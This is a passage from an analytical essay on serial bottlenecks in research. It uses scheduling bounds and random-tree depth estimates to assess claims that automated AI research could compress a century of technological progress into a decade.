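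The equations behind these models also assume that each improvement takes effect immediately, but developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go round this feedback loop once. He shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, growth can still be faster than exponential.

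In the table's last row, the thirteenth doubling takes less than a month and the later ones take even less time. If every new generation takes at least a month to train and test, each must bring a larger improvement than the one before for doublings to continue at that pace. More automated researchers might find those larger improvements, but they can't build on a system that is still in training.

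## Estimating the speed-up: total work, longest chain and shortest step

A training run that nobody can hurry is one kind of serial constraint. If a modeller knows which technologies have to come before which, four numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how much extra researchers would help:

- W, the work that all the missing technologies need together, in researcher-years
- p, the number of researchers
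- D, the depth, counted from what people already have
- τ, the minimum step time in years, including any time a team needs to learn the previous result

### Two limits and their sum

The project takes at least W/p years, because p researchers do at most p researcher-years of work in a year. It also takes at least Dτ years, because the longest chain has D steps and each takes at least τ years. The project therefore takes at least the larger of these two times.

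There is also an upper limit, provided nobody stands idle while there is a step they could usefully join. At any moment, either everyone is busy or someone is idle. The periods when everyone is busy add up to at most W/p years, since by then all the work is done. When someone is idle, every available step must already have as many people as it can use, so all these steps are moving at full speed. The longest remaining chain always begins with one of them, so it is getting shorter at full speed too, and this can go on for at most Dτ years in total. The time T therefore satisfies

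max(W/p, Dτ) ≤ T ≤ W/p + Dτ

The mathematician Ronald Graham proved limits of this kind in the 1960s for jobs shared among identical machines, and the computer scientist Richard Brent did so in 1974 for arithmetic on parallel computers. Both assumed that the planner knows every job and its prerequisites in advance. Researchers rarely know this, so applying these limits to discovery is only illustrative.

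Suppose a tree needs 10,000 researcher-years of work, has a depth of 20 and has a minimum step time of half a year. The longest chain then takes at least ten years.

| Researchers | W/p in years | Time needed in years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 to 110 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 to 20 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 to 11 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 to 10.1 |

Going from 100 researchers to 100,000 makes the project only about ten times as fast, and most of that gain comes from the first ten-fold increase. The turning point, where the two limits are equal, is at W/(Dτ), here 1,000 researchers. Going from one researcher to 1,000, also a thousand-fold increase, would make the project at least 500 times as fast.

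The upper limit is never more than twice the lower one. The gap is widest at the turning point, where the result depends on the shape of the tree. If the work is spread evenly over the 20 levels, 1,000 researchers can finish in about ten years. If nearly all of it lies in technologies that depend on the nineteenth step, most researchers are idle for the first nine and a half years, and the work then takes another ten.

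When steps differ in length, the sum of the minimum times along the slowest chain replaces Dτ. With one team per step, the slowest chain in the printing-press town takes 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 years. This method gives a range of 12 to 19 years for two teams, and the plan described at the start takes 12. The slowest chain may not have the most steps, since a single six-year drug trial takes longer than ten consecutive one-month experiments.

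The upper limit has the same form as Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs on many processors. With 100 researchers, up to 10 of the 110 years are serial, so extra effort can make the project at most 11 times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI agents, treating routine tasks as work the agents can share and the novel part, which needs human thought, as serial. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If writing a design takes a fifth of a project's time, even an infinitely fast writing tool makes the project only 1.25 times as fast. Neither calculation measures what AI tools have achieved.

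Extra researchers can also do more projects in the same time, a point that *The Novelty Bottleneck* credits to the computer scientist John Gustafson. In the example, 100,000 researchers would spend only about 1 percent of their time on the tree, so they could complete 100 such trees in parallel in 10 to 20 years.

### How deep is a tree that grows at random?

Nobody has a complete map of real technologies and their prerequisites, so estimates of depth usually assume a rule for how the tree grows. In one simple rule, the tree begins with one technology, and each new technology requires all f of its parents, which are chosen at random from the earlier ones. Mathematicians have studied this rule because it also describes randomly wired circuits, whose depth determines how long they take to produce an answer.

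According to *Longest path distance in random circuits* (Broutin and Fawzi, 2011), Tsukiji and Xhafa proved that the longest chain among n technologies grows like e·f·ln n, where f is the number of parents each technology has. With two parents each, the formula gives about 75 steps for a million technologies and 113 for a billion. Arya, Golin and Mehlhorn also studied the length of this chain.

The formula comes from counting chains. Technology number x has f parents drawn from the x earlier ones, so it has f/x links on average to any particular one of them. Summing over all possible chains, the expected number with d links is about (f ln n)^d/d!, which is close to (e·f·ln n/d)^d. Once d exceeds e·f·ln n, the number in brackets is below one and its d-th power soon becomes negligible, so there are almost certainly no chains that long.

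Other technologies in the same tree are shallower. The table gives results for technologies with two parents each, from Broutin and Fawzi and from *Long and short paths in uniform random recursive dags* (Devroye and Janson, 2009).

| Technology | Depth divided by ln n | Steps if n is a million |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest of all | 5.437 | 75 |
| Typical new one | 4.311 | 60 |
| Shallowest in the newer half | 2.156 | 30 |
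| Typical new one, if any one parent is enough | 0.373 | 5 |

The last row shows how much it matters whether a technology needs all its parents or just one of them. With ten parents instead of two, the deepest technology is 376 steps from the start if it needs all ten, whereas a typical technology that needs only one is about three steps away.

In this kind of tree, far fewer steps have to happen in sequence than the order of discovery suggests. The millionth technology comes after 999,999 others, but a large enough workforce could complete the whole tree in 75 rounds, or about 38 years at half a year per round.

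If each technology instead builds on the newest one, the depth grows in proportion to n, and a million technologies take 500,000 years at the same pace. Less extreme rules give results in between. If inventors choose parents only from the latest 100 technologies, every link goes back at most 100 places, so the depth is at least 10,000. If they choose from the newest tenth of the stock, the depth is at least 131. Broutin and Fawzi's results cover rules like this last one, where the depth still grows with ln n.

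Most old technologies are still used in new patents, which is evidence against the deepest trees. But this does not show that parents are random, and one indispensable recent parent is enough to lengthen a chain.

A forecaster needs to know the length of the longest chain of technologies that do not exist yet. Suppose a stock of a million technologies grows by 2 percent a year for a century, which multiplies it by 7.2. Counting chains of new technologies directly gives a maximum of about 19 steps. Subtracting the stock's initial depth from its final depth gives only about 11, which is too low because a long new chain can begin from a shallow old technology.

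### A century in a decade

If twenty steps must happen one after another within ten years, each can take half a year on average. Whether that is enough time matters for a prominent claim about AI. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI systems do as much research as people, a century of technological progress is likely to follow within ten years.

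Their estimate uses a formula like the ones in earlier growth models, in which technology grows at the rate

α · S^λ · A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 to account for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β at 2.4 to account for ideas becoming harder to find. To make progress ten times as fast for a decade, effort has to jump 21.5-fold at once (10^(1/0.75)) and then grow by 40 percent a year to offset the rising difficulty, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows five-fold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. Under the formula, that growth would produce more than 300 years of progress at today's rate.

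No step in this formula has to wait for another, so Dτ is effectively zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that some experiments have to follow others and that people can't easily hurry drug trials. They allow for this by giving physical labour and equipment a 30 percent weight in research and raising the required effort to about 10,000-fold. But in the revised formula, thought can still replace experiments without limit. With the same laboratories as before, ten million times as much thinking counts as about 80,000 times as much research. In a tree with a fixed depth and minimum step time, the extra thinking would count for much less once researchers had passed the turning point.

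MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a harsher version, which they credit to Phil Trammell, in which the work becomes harder to divide as the number of researchers grows. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort raises productivity growth from 1.5 percent to 19.6 percent a year, or about 13-fold. That is still enough for a century of progress in a decade, but it leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. They accept that the case is no longer clear when that difficulty is included.

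Their main reply is that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. This is a good argument about total progress, because a large workforce can always turn to shallow parts of the tree, but it doesn't show that any particular deep technology will arrive sooner. They also mention in a note that the average can fall if fast-moving fields lose economic weight. If half the economy improves by 20 percent a year and the other half by 1 percent, the average is 10.5 percent. If the fast half becomes so cheap that it shrinks to a tenth of the economy, the average falls to 2.9 percent.

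They also expect abundant thinking to make experiments more productive. AI researchers could plan each one in great detail, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation. But more computers don't always make a simulation faster. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives physical systems as an example of problems that computers may have to solve one step at a time. A simulation could still be far quicker than the experiment it replaces, since each computer step takes a tiny fraction of a second, but somebody has to check that its results match reality.

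### Amodei's limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar prediction for biology and medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in the five to ten years after AI is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and can run in millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He defines this AI the same way in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

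His argument, unlike the growth formula, deals with what has to happen in sequence. He thinks that major discoveries, such as new ways to edit genes or observe cells, drive more than half of progress in biology and arrive about once a year. Some depend on earlier ones, but he believes that many, perhaps most, do not, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. A century would bring about 100 such discoveries. Fitting them into a decade would leave half a year for each step if the longest chain contains 20 discoveries, and just over five weeks if all 100 form a single chain.

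Amodei cites the gene-editing tool CRISPR as evidence that researchers could go faster. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If only a lack of insight caused that delay, past gaps between discoveries greatly overstate the minimum step time. But missing tools are easy to overlook in hindsight, and a list of famous discoveries that came late is not a fair sample of all discoveries.

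Amodei expects a ten-fold acceleration rather than a hundred-fold one because cells and animals take time to grow, laboratories take time to build, and researchers need several rounds of experiments to learn what they cannot work out by logic. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years in five to ten. Both views can be right only if the longest chain of new steps in ten centuries of progress is much less than ten times as long as in one century. In the random tree with two parents, ten centuries of 2 percent growth produce a longest new chain of about 117 steps, roughly six times the figure for one century. If the first century of progress took just over a year, ten centuries would take a little over six years, so his two views are only just compatible in this model.

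Drug trials are a harder test. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. Twenty successive steps would take 15 years at nine months each, but a little over three years at two months each. He estimates about a year for a drug from start to finish, with only a few attempts in sequence, which would fit within a decade. Treatments for ageing don't fit as easily, because their effects take decades to appear. He suggests looking for reliable early signs of ageing to measure instead, and admits that people might not know within the decade whether they had doubled the human lifespan.

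The economics blog Marginal Revolution replied to Amodei's essay in the month it appeared. The post, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, arguing that human failings, institutions and laws limit progress more than he allows. In the example, if approvals stretched each step from six months to a year, the decade would become 20 years, and extra researchers could not shorten it.

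Producing a century's worth of new results in a decade seems much more plausible than producing, in that same decade, every technology the next century would otherwise have brought. The results can come from anywhere in the technology tree, but producing every technology requires completing the longest chains of prerequisites, and nobody has measured how long those chains are or how quickly anyone could complete each step.

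### How the estimate goes wrong

Errors in depth and step time multiply. If the depth could be from 10 to 40 and the minimum step time from a month to two years, the longest chain takes between 10 months and 80 years. This uncertainty is far larger than the factor of two between the scheduling limits.

The next table returns to the tree with 10,000 researcher-years of work and changes one assumption at a time. All the cases are invented.

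| What the estimate overlooked | Change to the example | Years with 100 researchers | Years with 100,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 100 to 110 | 10 to 10.1 |
| An alternative route | 12 steps instead of 20 | 100 to 106 | 6 to 6.1 |
| Wasted tests | Nine-tenths of all work fails | 1,000 to 1,010 | 10 to 11 |
| Duplicated effort | 1,000 times the effort counts as 178 | 100 to 110 | 10 to 10.6 |
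| Falling step times | One month instead of six | 100 to 102 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Late prerequisites | Five more steps, with little extra work | 100 to 113 | 12.5 to 12.6 |
| Starting on a guess | Two steps at a time | Not worthwhile | 5 to 5.3 |

A technology has an **alternative route** if it appears before one of its supposed prerequisites, or if two teams reach it in different ways. For example, digital organisms evolved the same function through different simpler ones. A depth taken from the history of a single invention is likely to be too high, because another route may be shorter.

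**Wasted tests** add far more work to a project than its successful steps account for. They also make extra effort more valuable. In the table, a thousand-fold increase in effort now makes the project about 100 times as fast instead of ten, because a large workforce can run the failed tests at the same time as the successful ones. This no longer holds if researchers need the result of one failure to choose the next test. If each step takes three successive rounds of experiments, the longest chain in the example takes 30 years.

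When several teams report the same result at about the same time, they have probably duplicated effort. The table uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of 0.75 for λ. The loss hardly matters with 100,000 researchers, who have time to spare, but with 1,000 it raises the range from 10–20 years to about 18–28. Coordination can also waste effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late project increases the communication burden with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950.

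One sign of **falling step times** is a shorter gap between a discovery and the first work that builds on it, with no change in the number of researchers. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes research projects that stall while people analyse data, design the next experiment or arrange the use of equipment. If five months of a six-month step are spent waiting for these tasks, automation could cut the step to one month. The paper suggests that automated laboratories could compress years of drug discovery into weeks, but this has not been measured, and automation cannot shorten the time a patient's body takes to respond. In the example, shorter steps hardly help 100 researchers, because they have too much work to do, but greatly help 100,000.

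A **late prerequisite** can stall a project even when everything on the list is ready. Suppose the printing-press town discovers only in year 7, when it has movable type, that ordinary ink will not cling to metal. It spends two years developing a better ink and finishes the press in year 14 instead of year 12. With unlimited teams and one year per step, the press takes four years instead of three.

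**Starting on a guess** is the only case in the table where researchers finish sooner than the true chain of prerequisites seems to allow, but they have to throw away some of their work. Vaccine makers did this in 2020 when they began production before their trials had ended. *Between Spark and Silicon* describes a milder form in which engineers start checking a design before they finish it, which shortens the project without adding work.

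The table assumes that each step has four possible results and that teams start the next step in four versions, one for each result. They then complete two steps every half-year and do two and a half times as much work. Abundant effort can shorten a chain this way, but the amount of work rises quickly. Running all 20 steps at once would require about 270 billion versions of the last one. Teams would also have to list the possible results of each step beforehand, which Kauffman thinks nobody can do for the adjacent possible.
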